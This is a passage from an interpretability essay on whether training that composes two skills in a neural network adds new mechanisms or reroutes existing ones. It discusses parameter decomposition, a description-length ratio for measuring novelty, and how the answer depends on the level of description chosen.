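The method also depends on how researchers define "simple". In the web version of their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say they aren't confident that their choice is optimal. The results are also hard to check. In one test, Braun and colleagues applied APD to the 50-neuron network, and it found a component for each of the 100 functions the network was supposed to compute. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network's success didn't come from computing those functions, so finding the expected components was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan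 to use their own network as a better test.

Decomposition could still help identify one kind of change. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a small case study, fine-tunes the 67-million-parameter model by adjusting components it already has. Researchers could similarly train only the strengths of existing components in a model that can compute f and g but can't chain them. If the model learned to compose them, the route from f to g must already have been there. If it learned only after they added one rank-one component, that would show that it needed a new connection and that a rank-one connection was enough.

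### Measuring how much is new

Instead of choosing between "new" and "rerouted", we could measure how much of a composed skill is new. The measure would be

bits needed to describe the change ÷ bits needed to describe the whole composed skill.

A value near 0 would mean that training mostly reused existing mechanisms, and a value near 1 would mean that it built the skill almost from scratch. A skill found inside a random network would also score near 1, because choosing the right subnetwork takes about as many bits as specifying the skill itself.

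Suppose f and g each cover 1,000 items and the network has 10,000 parts. A lookup table for their composition takes about 8,500 bits, while naming two of the network's parts and joining them takes about 30. If the composed skill also has 50 arbitrary exceptions, each adds about 20 bits, 10 for the colour and 10 for the animal. The table compares two rules for what the description may do with the old parts.

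| What training added | Description may only join old parts | Description may also copy and run them |
|---|---|---|
| A connection from f to g | 30 bits (0.4%) | 30 bits (0.4%) |
| The connection and 50 exceptions | about 1,000 bits (12%) | about 1,000 bits (12%) |
| A second copy of g | about 8,500 bits (100%) | about 30 bits (0.4%) |
| A direct table from colours to animals | about 8,500 bits (100%) | about 30 bits (0.4%) |

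A graded measure is most useful for the second row, because that network is mostly rerouted but has also learned something new. The last two rows show the measure's main weakness, which is that a short instruction such as "copy g to layer 18" or "list g(f(x)) for every colour" describes thousands of new entries, as long as the description can use the old parts as a program would.

The first rule seems better for studying training, because gradient descent can't carry out such an instruction. Ye and colleagues found that their networks could use each fact as a second step only after training with that fact in that position. But the rule is still a choice, and a different one can move a second copy from one end of the scale to the other.

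There is also no general way to compute the shortest description, so any measurement would be an estimate that depends on the encoding used. A short description also doesn't show that a connection already existed, for the reason given in the argument from size. None of the composition studies described so far reports such a ratio.

### Choosing a level of description

The remaining option is to accept that "new" depends on what we count as a part, and to say which parts we mean. The u-to-v example then has a clear answer at each level.

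| Parts we count | What training changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The skills f and g | f's result now reaches g | rerouting |
| Whole layers | the layer with D now turns u into v | new mechanism |
| Rank-one components | there is one more component | new mechanism |
| Individual weights | many numbers changed slightly | neither term applies |

These answers don't contradict one another, because they count different things. The same may be true of some studies that seem to disagree. A study that compares skills could report rerouting in the same model where a study that compares features reports new mechanisms, and both could be right.

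However, researchers could pick the level that gives the answer they want, so they should choose it before they see the results. They also have to show that the parts they name correspond to something in the network. Méloux and colleagues use a strict version of this requirement. If we change a value in the proposed algorithm and make the matching change in the network, both should give the same answer. More than one algorithm could still pass this test in their networks, so choosing a level reduces the number of possible explanations but doesn't always leave only one.

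There may be a level of description at which the distinction doesn't depend on our choices. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) suggests that real networks behave like noisy simulations of much larger networks in which few neurons are active at once. If each skill had its own neurons in the larger network, we could ask whether training added neurons there or only connections. But nobody knows how to recover that larger network from a language model, or whether only one would fit.

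Studying composition at the level of skills has a practical advantage because some predictions at that level don't depend on how we draw the circuit. In the red and fox example, editing g so that 3 gives "wolf" should change the composed answer whether we call D a wire, a new part, a change to f or a change to g. The edit can therefore show whether the composed skill still depends on the old g, but not what we should call D.

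Superposition makes even this test harder, because editing weights that g shares with other circuits changes those circuits too. The composed answer might change because the edit damaged the route from f. Researchers would therefore need to check that f still gives 3 for red, that colours with other numbers still lead to the right animals, and that the new answer is "wolf" rather than some other wrong answer.
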